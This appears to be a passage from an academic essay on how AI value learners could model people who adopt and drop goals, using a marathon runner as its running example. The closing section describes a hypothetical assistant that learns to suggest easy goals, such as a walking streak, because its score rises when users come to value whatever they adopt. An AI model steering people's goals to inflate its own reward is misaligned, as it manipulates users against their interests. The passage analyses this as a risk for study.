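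Nor does a switching model include anything like R₀, since each mode has its own complete reward function. We can sometimes recover R₀ from the results, though. Let d₁ be how much more a run is worth than the cello when the marathon is Ana's goal, and d₂ the same difference when the cello is her goal. If both goals carry the same bonus per morning, then

R₀(run) − R₀(cello) = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2

κ = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ 2

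In our model, d₁ is 1.5 and d₂ is −1.5, which correctly gives no underlying preference and a κ of 1.5. A mouse changes goals often enough for an observer to measure both differences. Ana has never had the cello as her goal, so the learner has no measurement of d₂.

The most recent of these methods can also learn something like a dropping rule. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes a small neural network that uses everything an agent has done so far to estimate which of several goals it now has. The network was tested on a simulated agent crossing a grid towards one corner. Each barrier the agent met raised its chance of giving up and heading back by 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 90%. The network was not given the number of barriers met, but its estimates followed that number closely and switched sharply after repeated barriers.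 A method that stores only the current goal cannot track this number.

The network also predicted the mice better than the method of Ke and colleagues, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73 (closer to zero is better). A single reward function scored −0.87. It is less clear whether the network recovers the right rewards. In the grid, its error for the original goal was higher than that of a method with only one reward function (2.40 compared with 2.06), but its error for the goal of heading back was lower (5.60 compared with 6.74).

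Better prediction does not establish how many goals there are, either. When Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people operating a robot arm, four goals corresponded to recognisable phases such as grasping and carrying. Predictions kept improving up to six goals, the most they tried, but with five or more the phases became too short to name. A learner that relied on prediction alone might divide Ana's marathon into a goal for hills and a goal for flat ground. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the number of modes as something to infer, but assumes that each recording comes from a single mode, so someone would first have to divide Ana's year into separate stretches.

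Letting the reward change also gives a learner more ways to go wrong. If the reward can change at every step, the learner can explain Ana's run in the rain on Tuesday by supposing that she liked rain that day. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the usual ambiguity about rewards then arises at every step, and proposes favouring explanations with few changes in reward. This suits people who keep their goals for months, but it would lead the learner to overlook a goal that Ana adopted on Monday and dropped on Wednesday.

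A learner could also keep one reward function but let it depend on the past. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) presents a method for inferring "reward machines" from behaviour. A reward machine has a few internal states, and particular events move it between them, which changes what earns a reward. Ana's machine could start in a state where split times are worth nothing and, when she enters the race, move to one where they matter. This is a workable version of the single function that a defender of the standard assumption might propose. But the learner needs an event it can record, and Ana adopted her goal before she had entered any race.

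### Subgoals and the steps of a plan

Long before October, Ana has to buy shoes, enter the race and run 30 kilometres. A learner might mistake any of these for something she wants for its own sake. Subgoal models divide behaviour into stretches, each aimed at an intermediate target. In the simplest version, the reward for subgoal g is

R_g(s) = C if s = g, and 0 otherwise

where C is a positive number that is the same for every subgoal. The person then chooses actions by the noisy-choice formula.

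Bernard Michini and Jonathan How proposed a version in 2012 that doesn't require the number of subgoals in advance. Before looking at an action, the learner gives each existing subgoal a probability proportional to the number of other actions already assigned to it, and gives a new subgoal a probability proportional to a constant α. Suppose it has assigned six actions to buying shoes and three to entering the race, and α is 1. The probability that the next action belongs to buying shoes is then 0.6, to entering the race 0.3, and to a new subgoal 0.1. The learner revises these probabilities according to how well each subgoal explains the action.

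Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, improved this method by making actions close together in space or time more likely to share a subgoal. Their method infers a set of subgoals from recorded situations and actions, and predicts what the person would do in other situations. It did better than the original method and other alternatives on every task they tried, even when the true reward was spread over many places.

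These models explain why Ana can head in different directions on different days without changing her mind about anything. But they favour a subgoal because she has often pursued it, not because it is worth pursuing, and C gives every subgoal the same worth. They also don't represent that the shoes are for the marathon. If the organisers cancelled the race, Šošić and colleagues' model would not predict that she would stop looking for shoes.

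The related options framework describes behaviour as a set of routines, called options, each with its own rule for when to stop. That rule could serve as our threshold θ. But an option is only a way of acting, so a learner that has identified Ana's training routine still has to work out what she gets from it.

### Inferring the goal behind a plan

Unlike switching models, Bayesian goal inference assumes that the person has one goal throughout, and explains complications in her behaviour by how she plans. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted a machine to recognise a goal even from a failed attempt, as an 18-month-old child can.

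The agent in their model has a goal g with probability P(g). It searches for a plan until it reaches a search limit, then follows the partial plan it has found. It plans again only if that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The agent resembles the planners Bratman describes, because it treats its plans as settled until it has reason to reconsider them.

The learner starts with a set of guesses about the agent's goal, each of which pairs a goal with the first steps of a plan. Whenever the agent moves, the learner extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It periodically discards poor guesses and tries new ones, including goals it had ruled out.

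One test used a maze in which the agent needed keys to reach one of three gems. In one case, the agent got stuck after using its only key on a door that brought it closer to the blue gem. The learner still concluded that the agent wanted the blue gem. Over ten journeys, the learner's estimates correlated at 0.89 with those of eight people, compared with 0.51 for a form of inverse reinforcement learning that attributes mistakes to random actions. When five people played the game, the learner's best guess was right 79 per cent of the time after it had seen three quarters of the journey.

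In the restaurant game, an agent that follows this model would plan a new route after the drift to the restaurant it had originally chosen, because its goal never changes. A learner using this model could therefore explain why a student went to the farther restaurant without concluding that she liked the food there better. But the model has no rule for dropping goals, so it has trouble accounting for the 15 of 50 students who changed restaurants. The modeller also has to supply P(g), and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made every goal equally likely in their tests.

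Later work has mostly made goal inference faster or enlarged the set of possible goals. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers a goal from a single picture. For example, if the picture shows an agent standing beside a green key, the agent probably wants the gem behind the green door. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) doesn't need a list of goals. It generates plausible goals from cues in the scene, then rejects those that would make the person's actions irrational.

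*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the same idea to robots. Someone demonstrates a task one to three times, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A model trained on images and text proposes explanations written as short computer programs. A planner then scores how sensible the demonstration would have been if each explanation were true, and the model uses the scores to improve its explanations. The success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than for robots that plan without this check.

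The model that proposes these programs draws on general patterns in what people want, which is more informative than treating all goals as equally likely. Those patterns would suggest that someone running at dawn in January is training for something, but they wouldn't explain why Ana chose running over the cello. Other recent work still takes the probabilities of goals as given, including *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) and *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026). The latter notes that modellers often make them equal.

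Our adoption rule could replace P(g). The learner would then expect people to adopt goals that serve their underlying values, and could learn about those values from the goals they adopt. A single goal isn't much evidence, but Ana has adopted others. If most of them involved getting better at something difficult, the learner could infer that she values this and predict that she would have taken up the cello as readily as the marathon.

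Another difference from our model is that the goal usually supplies the whole reward. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), for example, the reward depends on the situation, the action and the goal, with no separate term for what the person cares about apart from the goal. A machine that treated the marathon as Ana's only reward would help her run it despite her sore tendon. In our model, R₀ still counts while she has the goal, so the pain lowers the value of running.

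Researchers could also measure how readily people give up. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes a method for choosing the environments that reveal the most about how a person plans rather than what she wants. A similar experiment could estimate θ by making a goal gradually harder to reach and recording when people drop it.

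### Values that depend on other values

To replace P(g) with the adoption rule, a learner has to know how a goal serves a person's other values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes representing values as a network in which some outcomes matter because of their effects on others. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

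where r(o) is what o is worth in itself and x₁, x₂ and so on are the outcomes it affects. In its simple form, the impact on an outcome x can be written as

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

In other words, it is how much x matters multiplied by how much o changes the chance of x, using the person's own probabilities.

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is 10 units worse for her than not having it, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 units to her, although r is zero. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A standard learner that sees her at the clinic may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would be right about V but wrong about r, and would have no reason to infer that she'd also like to avoid flu in other ways.

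De Font-Reaulx focuses mainly on predicting values that people never get a chance to show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. Similarly, a learner that knows Ana runs for her health can predict that she would want to know if she had a heart condition.

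The formula describes a person's values at one moment, so it doesn't show what happens when she adopts a goal. Suppose finishing a marathon is worth 20 units more to Ana than not finishing one, in both January and February. In January, before she adopts the goal, a 30-kilometre run on Sunday would raise her chance of finishing the October race from 1 to 2 per cent, so its impact is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 units. In February, she intends to do the rest of the training, so the same run raises her chance from 70 to 75 per cent and its impact is 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit. The run is now five times as valuable to her, although what she values for its own sake hasn't changed.

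So adoption can change the links alone, because they depend on what Ana expects herself to do. The planning theory would predict this. It also fits the revealing reading, as long as finishing was already worth 20 units to her. Given her network and plans, a learner could calculate the new value of the run without adding anything to r.

Her split times are harder to explain this way, because the formula is meant to count only what an outcome causes. A fast kilometre is mostly a sign that Ana is fit, and she would be just as fit if her watch had stopped. Seeing the time may help her adjust her training, which gives it some impact. But if a slow final kilometre spoils her morning even when she has nothing to adjust, the network must include another source of value. Perhaps r has risen for fast kilometres, as on the causal reading, or they affect something else she cares about, such as her friends'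 respect.

We can represent the constitutive reading with either r or the links. We could raise r for finishing the marathon while it is Ana's goal and lower it again when she gives up. Or we could add an outcome called "achieving my goals", with a constant r of 5, and link the marathon to it in January. Finishing then gains 5 units when she adopts the goal and loses them when she drops it, although no r changes.

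The two versions give the same values for Ana's marathon, but they generalise differently to other goals. If "achieving my goals" has a constant worth, the learner should expect that adopting the cello course as a goal instead would also add 5 units to the value of finishing it. A defender of the revealing reading could argue that Ana always valued achieving her goals, and that the marathon is only the latest means of doing so. A defender of the constitutive reading could reply that nobody can achieve a goal she doesn't have, so the marathon has this worth only because Ana adopted it. Both accept every number in the network, but they disagree about whether to call the 5 units an old value or a new one.

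Cancelling the race, like closing the restaurant, would help distinguish changed links from a changed r. With the race cancelled, Sunday's long run can't help Ana finish it, so if the run still matters to her as much as before, r has probably risen.

### Preference models before and after a goal

Preference models have the same problem when they combine answers from different times. Suppose Ana chooses an early run over a lie-in 20 per cent of the time in January and 80 per cent of the time in February. In the Bradley–Terry model, the run's score is 1.39 units below the lie-in's in January and 1.39 above it in February. If a learner pools equal numbers of answers from the two months, the run wins half the time and the scores come out equal. Equal scores imply that Ana is indifferent, although she preferred the lie-in in January and the run in February.

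The result also depends on when people answer. If 90 per cent of the answers come from February, the run wins 74 per cent of the time overall and scores 1.05 units higher. A learner that collected more answers in January would infer a different score for the same woman. Pooling answers from many people with different goals causes a similar problem, even if none of them changes her mind.

One remedy is to make the scores depend on the goal g and the time t:

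P(x preferred to y, given g and t) = σ(r(x, g, t) − r(y, g, t))

With this formula, Ana's January and February answers no longer conflict. The formula would need to include only the goal if the goal's effects disappeared when she gave it up. It also includes the time because training may have changed her tastes, in which case her answers in November, when she has no goal, would differ from her January answers.

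The drawback is that the learner needs separate data for each combination of goal and time. If Ana might have any of 50 goals, and estimating the scores for each takes 200 comparisons, the learner needs 10,000 comparisons before accounting for time. It can reduce this number by assuming, as in our model, that a score is the sum of an underlying part and a bonus for progress. Ana's answers while pursuing one goal then help estimate the underlying part for all the others.

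The learner also has to identify which goal Ana has. Suppose it has equal numbers of answers from before and after adoption, but assigns a fifth of each to the wrong group. Ana then prefers the run in 68 per cent of the comparisons labelled "marathon", and the run's advantage shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Asking Ana about her goal at the same time as her preferences would avoid most of these errors, if she has made up her mind.

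An assistant that works with Ana for months would need to keep checking. Some designs avoid the issue by handling one task at a time. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024), a robot works out what help a person needs from what she says and what she has been doing. Her overall goal, such as organising the bedroom, stays the same for the whole episode. Assuming a fixed goal is reasonable for an afternoon of tidying, but not over a year in Ana's case.

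*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies how AI tools for joint creative work handle their users' intentions, identifies a further problem, which is that current tools rarely distinguish how clear an intention is from how committed the user is to it. An assistant might be 95 per cent sure that Ana has the October marathon in mind while she is still only considering it. In our model, the 95 per cent would be the probability that g is the marathon, but g has no value for a goal she is merely considering. Adding one would let the assistant find race dates for her but hold off on paying the entry fee.

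*How Systems Treat Intent* suggests that future tools could offer a preview when commitment is weak and act when it is strong. Users could also mark an intention as provisional, let the tool experiment with it, or commit to some parts and leave others open. For example, Ana could commit to running the marathon but not yet to finishing in four hours. This would give the learner better information than her Sunday runs, which look much the same whether or not she has settled on a time.

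The table lists which readings each kind of model can express. A model that can express a reading may still be unable to confirm it from behaviour.

| Model | Revealing | Causal | Constitutive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward function | Yes | No | No, unless the reward depends on her history |
| Gradually changing rewards (Ashwood and colleagues) | Yes, if the weights stay constant | Yes, as a gradual change with no stated cause | Poorly, because adoption can be sudden |
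| Switching rewards (Ke and colleagues; Sheng and colleagues) | Only if every mode has the same reward | Yes, as a switch that outlasts the goal | Yes, as a reward that lasts as long as the mode |
| Reward machines (Topper and colleagues) | Yes, if every state has the same reward | Yes, if dropping the goal does not restore the old state | Yes, if adopting and dropping are events the learner can record |
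| Subgoals (Šošić and colleagues) | Partly, since subgoals can be steps towards something else | No | Partly, since each reward applies only during its own stretch |
| Bayesian goal inference (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Only if underlying values determine P(g) | No | Partly, since the goal supplies the reward but she cannot drop it |
| Value network (de Font-Reaulx) | Yes, through changed links | Yes, if r can change over time | Yes, through r or through a link to achieving her goals |
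| Pooled preference model | Yes | No | No |
| Preference model with goal and time | Yes, if scores ignore both | Yes, through the effect of time | Yes, through the effect of the goal |
| Goal-variable model | Yes, with κ at zero and R₀ constant | Yes, if pursuing the goal changes R₀ | Yes, with κ above zero and R₀ constant |

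## Which value the learner should serve

Suppose a learner has fitted the goal-variable model to Ana and correctly inferred what she cared about in January, which goal she has adopted, and how much the goal adds to the worth of each outcome. It still has to decide which of these to act on.

Suppose Ana makes it to the start in October. She reaches 30 kilometres in 2 hours 53 minutes, with worsening tendon pain. She wants to go on, and asks the assistant in her earpiece what pace would still get her to the finish in four hours. She has 67 minutes for the last 12.2 kilometres, so she needs to average 5 minutes 29 seconds per kilometre. It is not obvious whether the assistant should just give her that number.

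Suppose a torn tendon would take away 30 units of what Ana cared about in January, such as her health, and finishing at any speed is worth 5 units in the same terms. Finishing in four hours is worth another 20 because that is her target.

| Option | Chance of finishing | Chance of tearing the tendon | Worth by her underlying values | Worth with the target included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 5:29 per kilometre | 60%, in four hours | 40% | −9 | 3 |
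| Jog and walk to the finish | 90%, well outside four hours | 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop now | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both columns describe Ana accurately, but the best option differs between them. Holding the pace is best if her target counts in full and by far the worst if it doesn't count at all. It beats a slow finish only if reaching four hours is worth more than 17.5 units to her as a goal.

### The goal she has now

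The assistant could serve Ana's current goal and tell her to run at 5:29. She set her target knowing that the last quarter of a marathon hurts, and an assistant that gave up on people's goals whenever pursuing them became unpleasant would be useless to anyone attempting something difficult. The tendon is also hers to risk, though the assistant would still mention the danger, because a tear would end her chance of finishing in four hours as well.

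But people can want things they know are bad for them. Sidgwick raises this objection in *Methods of Ethics* to Hobbes's idea that a person's good is whatever he desires. His examples are a man who drinks champagne that is sure to disagree with him and one who wants revenge when he knows he would do better to make peace.

Ana's request may not match her original goal. If someone had asked her in September, she would probably have said that she should slow down for a tearing tendon but not for heavy legs. If so, her goal was never to run four hours whatever happened, and an assistant that takes her request literally fails to serve that goal. A defender of this approach can build such exceptions into the goal, but the assistant has to know why she adopted the goal to know what the exceptions are.

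### The values behind the goal

An assistant that served Ana's underlying values, such as her health, would advise her to give up her four-hour goal, jog and walk to the finish, and stop if the pain got worse.

The case for this is that Ana's target was only a way of getting something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences often derive from their values, and that a good assistant recognises that these values can take priority over an immediate request. If Ana had asked for directions to a shop to buy milk, she would want to know that the shop was closed, even though she hadn't asked.

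Applied consistently, however, this policy would have prevented her from keeping any goal for long. When the offer of free cello lessons came in June, an assistant guided by her underlying values alone would have told her to switch, and to switch again whenever something else looked slightly better. It might not have let her start, since three short runs a week would do about as much for her health with less risk to her tendons.

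The assistant could avoid this by following Bratman's advice and reopening a plan only when there is obviously something to gain. It would then have mentioned the tendon but not the cello. But it would still treat the four-hour goal as worth nothing in itself, and help Ana reach it only because people do better when they stick to their plans. That seems to leave out something that matters to someone in the middle of a race.

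### A goal for the length of a race

It leaves out something close to Sidgwick's observation about players who want to win only once a game has started. He adds that they generally need this "transient desire to win the game" to enjoy the struggle fully, and that winning can then give them keen pleasure, even though they didn't care about it beforehand.

Nguyen's *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019) develops this into an account of what he calls striving play. An achievement player wants to win, for its own sake or for something that follows, such as money. A striving player takes on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. One of his examples of striving play is running marathons for one's health. Marathon runners don't usually care about being at the finish line as such, or they would take a taxi.

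He calls the goals of such games disposable ends. For example, friends open a new board game and learn that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. Within an hour they care intensely about green tokens, and when the game is over they put the tokens in a bag and stop caring about them.

A player's choices outside the game help show which kind of player she is. Nguyen used to play racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and they were evenly matched. He imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen could reasonably refuse because the lessons would ruin his games with his wife. A learner could look for similar evidence about Ana. If she turned down a flat, fast course for a hilly one that she and her brother would enjoy more, her time probably matters to her mainly as something to strive for. Her training is weaker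 evidence, since a striving player may also train to make the struggle more rewarding.

Nguyen considers an argument by Elijah Millgram that casts doubt on whether a borrowed desire like this is real. In Millgram's example, a car salesman takes a pill that makes him want moonroofs, so that he can sell them with enthusiasm. When he buys a car for himself, he remembers why he took the pill and won't pay extra for a moonroof, so Millgram concludes that he never really wanted one. Nguyen agrees about the salesman, who needed only to have the desire. But a striving player has to act on hers, because she gets the struggle only if she actually tries to win. So Ana's reason for wanting a four-hour time is also a reason to pursue it, at least during the race.

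A learner can therefore go wrong in two ways. First, it could ignore the target and tell her at 10 kilometres that her time doesn't really matter. That would spoil the run and could defeat the assistant's own purpose. Sidgwick observes that a man who keeps his main aim fixed on his own pleasure "does not catch the full spirit of the chase", and a runner whose assistant keeps reminding her about her health is in much the same position.

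The learner could also wrongly carry Ana's target over into the rest of her life. On Monday, having seen how much she was willing to suffer to reach her four-hour target, it might look for another race in six weeks and advise her to miss a friend's wedding to run it. A torn tendon makes this mistake serious even on race day, because Ana would live with the injury for months in which a four-hour finish may mean very little to her.

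So striving play does not imply that the assistant should help Ana hold the pace. Nguyen thinks that a player's wider self stays alert while she is absorbed in a game, and that a fire alarm or a message from a friend in distress gives her a reason to stop. A tearing tendon seems to be the same kind of reason. Ana may not lose 20 units by stopping. Nguyen says that when a host abandons a game of charades because it is making the guests miserable, winning comes to seem pointless, rather than remaining valuable but being outweighed.

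Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that people separate games from life so neatly. In her experience, even absorbed players stay alert to their relations with the others, and some who set out to enjoy the struggle slip into simply wanting to win. She dislikes Monopoly partly because her ability to revel in ruining people shows something about her real character. Camp also points out that the same behaviour fits the theory that striving players only pretend to care about winning. She prefers to treat the desire to win as genuine because it often mixes with a person's other motives.

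If Camp is right, a learner can't assume that Ana stops caring about her target time when she crosses the finish line. She may have started out wanting a good struggle and have come to want the time itself. Sidgwick describes a similar change in a man who finds his life dull and takes up scientific work just to have an occupation. He finds the work irksome at first but ends up eager for the result. The learner would have to find out after the race whether the target still mattered to Ana.

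### What Ana would endorse on reflection

At 30 kilometres Ana is exhausted and in pain, and she doesn't know exactly what is wrong with her leg. The assistant could base its advice on whether she would still endorse her goal if she were rested, well informed and thinking clearly. If she would accept a 40 per cent chance of a tear in that state, it should give her the pace, and otherwise it should advise her to slow down.

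This approach has a clear advantage over serving either Ana's current goal or her January values, because it lets the assistant discount her exhaustion without discounting everything that has happened to her since January. On reflection, she may be glad that she came to care about her time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some promise in serving people's informed preferences, and favour giving more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. By that standard, what Ana planned in September counts for more than what she says at 30 kilometres.

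There may be no single answer to what Ana would endorse. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. The view works well for mistakes about facts. Someone who loves a simple robot with no feelings, thinking it is a puppy, would stop caring about its happiness if he knew what it was. Likewise, if Ana thinks she has a cramp but it is a tear, the assistant can tell her.

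Many conflicts remain after a person knows all the facts. Ana might know the exact risk and still be torn between her pride and three months without running. Carlsmith worries that different ways of idealising her could resolve this conflict differently. If she talks to a surgeon and then to a friend who limped to the finish in 3:59 and has never regretted it, she might reach the opposite conclusion from the one she would reach if she talked to the friend first. One of his own examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists, which raises the question of whether an altruist's idealised self should have read it.

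Letting Ana choose the method herself may not settle the question, because she may be torn about that too, and asking which method she would choose after idealisation is circular. Carlsmith compares this to picking the best voting procedure by a vote held under the best voting procedure. An idealised Ana's approval of the process that produced her doesn't help much, because a brainwashed Ana might approve of hers too.

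He concludes that people can't keep trying forever to match what a better version of themselves would want. At some point they have to decide, and their decision partly creates the self whose values count. If this applies to Ana, then until she makes up her mind, there may be no fact about whether she would endorse going on. An assistant that told her "on reflection you would stop" would then be making the decision for her while appearing to report it.

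A defender can reply that idealised versions of a person may agree about a great deal, as Carlsmith allows. Hardly any version of Ana would accept a certain rupture to save a few minutes, or give up her target because of a blister. The assistant could also idealise her only a little, by imagining her without the exhaustion and the false beliefs but not as all-knowing. Both replies seem right to me, but they may not settle the case of a 40 per cent risk, where a slightly idealised Ana might still be undecided.

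### Values that the race may change

Reflection helps even less when the choice will change the person who later reflects on it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives adopting a child and emigrating as examples. Someone's present values might favour staying childless, while the values she would have as a parent would favour having the child.

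Asking people afterwards whether they are glad may not settle such cases. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a problem that Paul and Cass Sunstein found with using this test to justify government nudges. If a nudge leads people to a choice that transforms them, they may approve of the nudge only because the choice changed their values.

The same could happen to Ana. Suppose that holding the pace would leave her permanently valuing the four-hour target at 20 units, while slowing down would let that value fade to 4. She would later rate a slow finish at 1.5 either way, but she would rate holding the pace at 3 if she had held it and at −6.6 if she had slowed down. She would approve of whichever choice she made, so the assistant can't use her later approval to decide which to recommend.

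Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that she should rely on her current beliefs about what will happen, but judge the outcomes by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose four hours is worth 20 units to Ana during the race and will be worth 4 to her over the following year, whatever she does. If w is the weight on the Ana who is running, the average is

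20w + 4(1 − w)

This exceeds 17.5 only if w is more than about 0.84. Giving some weight to Ana's values in January, when she had no target, further weakens the case for holding the pace. So in this example the assistant can recommend slowing down without knowing the right weights, as long as her values during the hour of the race don't get nearly all the weight.

The weights matter much more when someone is deciding whether to have a child, because she may live with her new values for decades. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is hard to say how much past, present and future selves should count, and that the approach neglects what unites them as one person. Ana in the race is carrying out a plan she made earlier, for a self who will remember it, but an average treats these three selves almost as strangers whose interests must be weighed against each other.

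Agnes Callard describes the connection between these selves differently. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she distinguishes self-cultivation, in which someone acquires skills or habits that serve the values they already have, from aspiration, in which they work to acquire new values. According to *Aspiration*, The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her book on the subject, she rejects the idea that a person decides once to be changed and the change then simply unfolds.

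*Proleptic Reasons* gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. She can't yet fully grasp its value, but she knows her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. Callard argues that her reason for listening can't come from her current desires alone, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying values one already has. Her current desires may include an ordinary desire to become a person who loves music. That would explain why she goes to concerts, but she would still not know what there is to love, which is what she is trying to learn.

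If Ana is an aspirant, neither her January values nor her present ones are the right standard, because she regards both as incomplete. The assistant would have to judge where she is heading. DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self* quotes Callard as saying that at some point it becomes fitting to tell an aspirant "try harder, you can do this" or "give up, this isn't working for you". She reserves this for people who have the relevant expertise and know the aspirant well. An assistant that has followed Ana's training for nine months might qualify.

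This doesn't automatically favour holding the pace. Ana may be growing into the outlook of an experienced runner, who knows when to ease off. But the idea is dangerous, because an assistant could use it to justify almost any advice by appealing to values that Ana doesn't have yet. The assistant should at least be able to point to something she has said or done that shows she wants to acquire those values.

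### Leaving the question open

The assistant could also try only to keep Ana able to reconsider, without choosing among her values. It would tell her the risk and suggest that she run gently to the medical station at 32 kilometres and decide there. If she ran those two kilometres at six minutes each, she would then need to run each remaining kilometre in 5 minutes 23 seconds, six seconds faster than if she hadn't slowed down. If she still wanted the original pace, the assistant would give it to her.

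This policy makes sense because slowing down leaves Ana more options. If she slows down and regrets it, she can try for four hours again in the spring, but if she tears her tendon, she may not be able to. The assistant can see this without knowing which of her selves has the right values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a deeper argument for a similar policy, as part of a case against making people's preferences the target of alignment at all. A preference leaves out why a person ranks one thing above another, and people construct their preferences from values such as health or beauty, sometimes without having decided how much of one they would give up for another. The table above relies on Ana having an exchange rate between her tendon and her target. If she has none, a learner that infers correctly will find none, and comparing 3 with 1.5 is meaningless.

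They also distinguish learning what one wants from genuine changes of value, which may result from drift or an act of will. After such a change, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so the preferences themselves don't determine which the learner should serve.

They would instead align an assistant with the standards of its role. A good assistant, they suggest, does not claim certainty about a person's values. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values grow without manipulating them, and it respects other people. They think developers already do something like this when asking people to judge a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or truthfulness, since the judges are applying a standard and need not be expressing what they want for themselves.

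A defender of preferences can reply that the standards for a good assistant must come from somewhere, and the obvious source is what people want from their assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on the standards, which brings people's preferences back in, although as one input among others. They also concede that learning a reward function is appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Pacing a runner is probably such a task while she is healthy, but not once she gets hurt.

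Their standards conflict in Ana's case, which is a harder problem. Respecting her autonomy favours giving her the pace, but respecting the values behind her request favours urging her to slow down. They don't claim to have a definitive account of the ideal assistant, and without one it is unclear how hard the assistant should press her.

Offering Ana a chance to reconsider is not neutral either. In Richard Holton's example, a smoker keeps her resolution by not reconsidering it, and an assistant that asks Ana every kilometre whether she is sure may wear her down. It also seems odd to say that the assistant respects her judgement by asking her to decide when she is least able to. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, remarks that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

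The assistant could reduce both problems by asking Ana in September what would justify interrupting her, then leaving her alone during the race unless one of those things happened. This would fit Sidgwick's view that people are generally happiest in a "sort of alternating rhythm" between absorption in something and attention to their own good. But if Ana has asked the assistant to stop her and then tells it to be quiet, it has to choose between what she wanted in September and what she wants in October. A separate problem is that its choice of when to speak can affect which goals she keeps.

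### What depends on whether commitments create reasons

The last column of the table adds the worth of the target to everything else Ana cares about. Whether an assistant should do this depends on whether and when a commitment gives a person reasons, which is disputed. Broome would deny that Ana's decision gives her any reason to hold the pace, so the 20 units would count only if something else justified them, such as the benefit to her of succeeding. On Chang's view, Ana's commitment can't change what she ought to do if her other reasons clearly favour slowing down, as they do in the table. Raz might accept adding the target's worth, provided the goal is worthwhile.

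The severity of the injury determines how much this matters. If Ana has a slight strain, and her other reasons for pressing on and easing off are on a par, Chang can say that her commitment settles it. Broome can say that either choice is reasonable and that the assistant may as well give her what she asks for. If a rupture is nearly certain, all three would presumably want her to slow down. They are most likely to disagree about risks in between, where a goal that added to her reasons could change what she should do.

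An assistant that is unsure who is right can compare how much Ana would lose from each mistake. She loses 1.5 units if it advises a slow finish when the target should count in full, and 10.5 if it helps her hold the pace when the target should not count at all. The assistant would therefore have to be more than 87.5 per cent confident that the target counts in full before recommending the faster pace. The exact figure depends on the invented numbers, but wrongly recommending the faster pace will often be the worse mistake when an injury could outlast the goal.

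Some advice makes sense on every view. The assistant should tell Ana how likely a tear is, because a tear would be bad for her target, her health and any later attempt. It should mention that she could drop the target and still finish, which she may not have considered. If she can no longer run fast enough to finish in four hours, it should tell her, since nobody in this debate thinks she has reason to chase a time she can't achieve.

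The assistant should also not give Ana a slower pace and let her believe it is fast enough. Even an assistant concerned only with her tendon has a reason not to lie, because Ana has a watch and would soon find out, and she would then have little reason to believe its next warning. After the race, it should ask her whether she still wants to run four hours before it plans anything around another attempt.

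## When the learner affects which goals people adopt

An assistant that works with Ana for months will influence which goals she adopts, as well as how she pursues them. Suppose her tendon has healed by November and she is thinking of trying for four hours again in the spring. The assistant could help her with that, or it could suggest a streak of 100 daily walks, which its app would count.

She values the marathon target at 10 units and has a 40 per cent chance of reaching it. She values the streak at only 2 now, but if she took it up, she would come to value it at 10 and would have a 95 per cent chance of completing it.

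| Goal | Chance of success | Expected worth, scored after she adopts it | Expected worth, scored by her values before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour marathon | 40% | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Streak of walks | 95% | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 |

If the assistant's score depends on what Ana values once she has a goal, it scores higher by suggesting the streak, and would score higher still by suggesting a goal she could not fail to reach. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an assistant that learns by trial and error will find that suggesting easy goals raises its score. Even a hint that works one time in ten adds 0.55 to its expected score.

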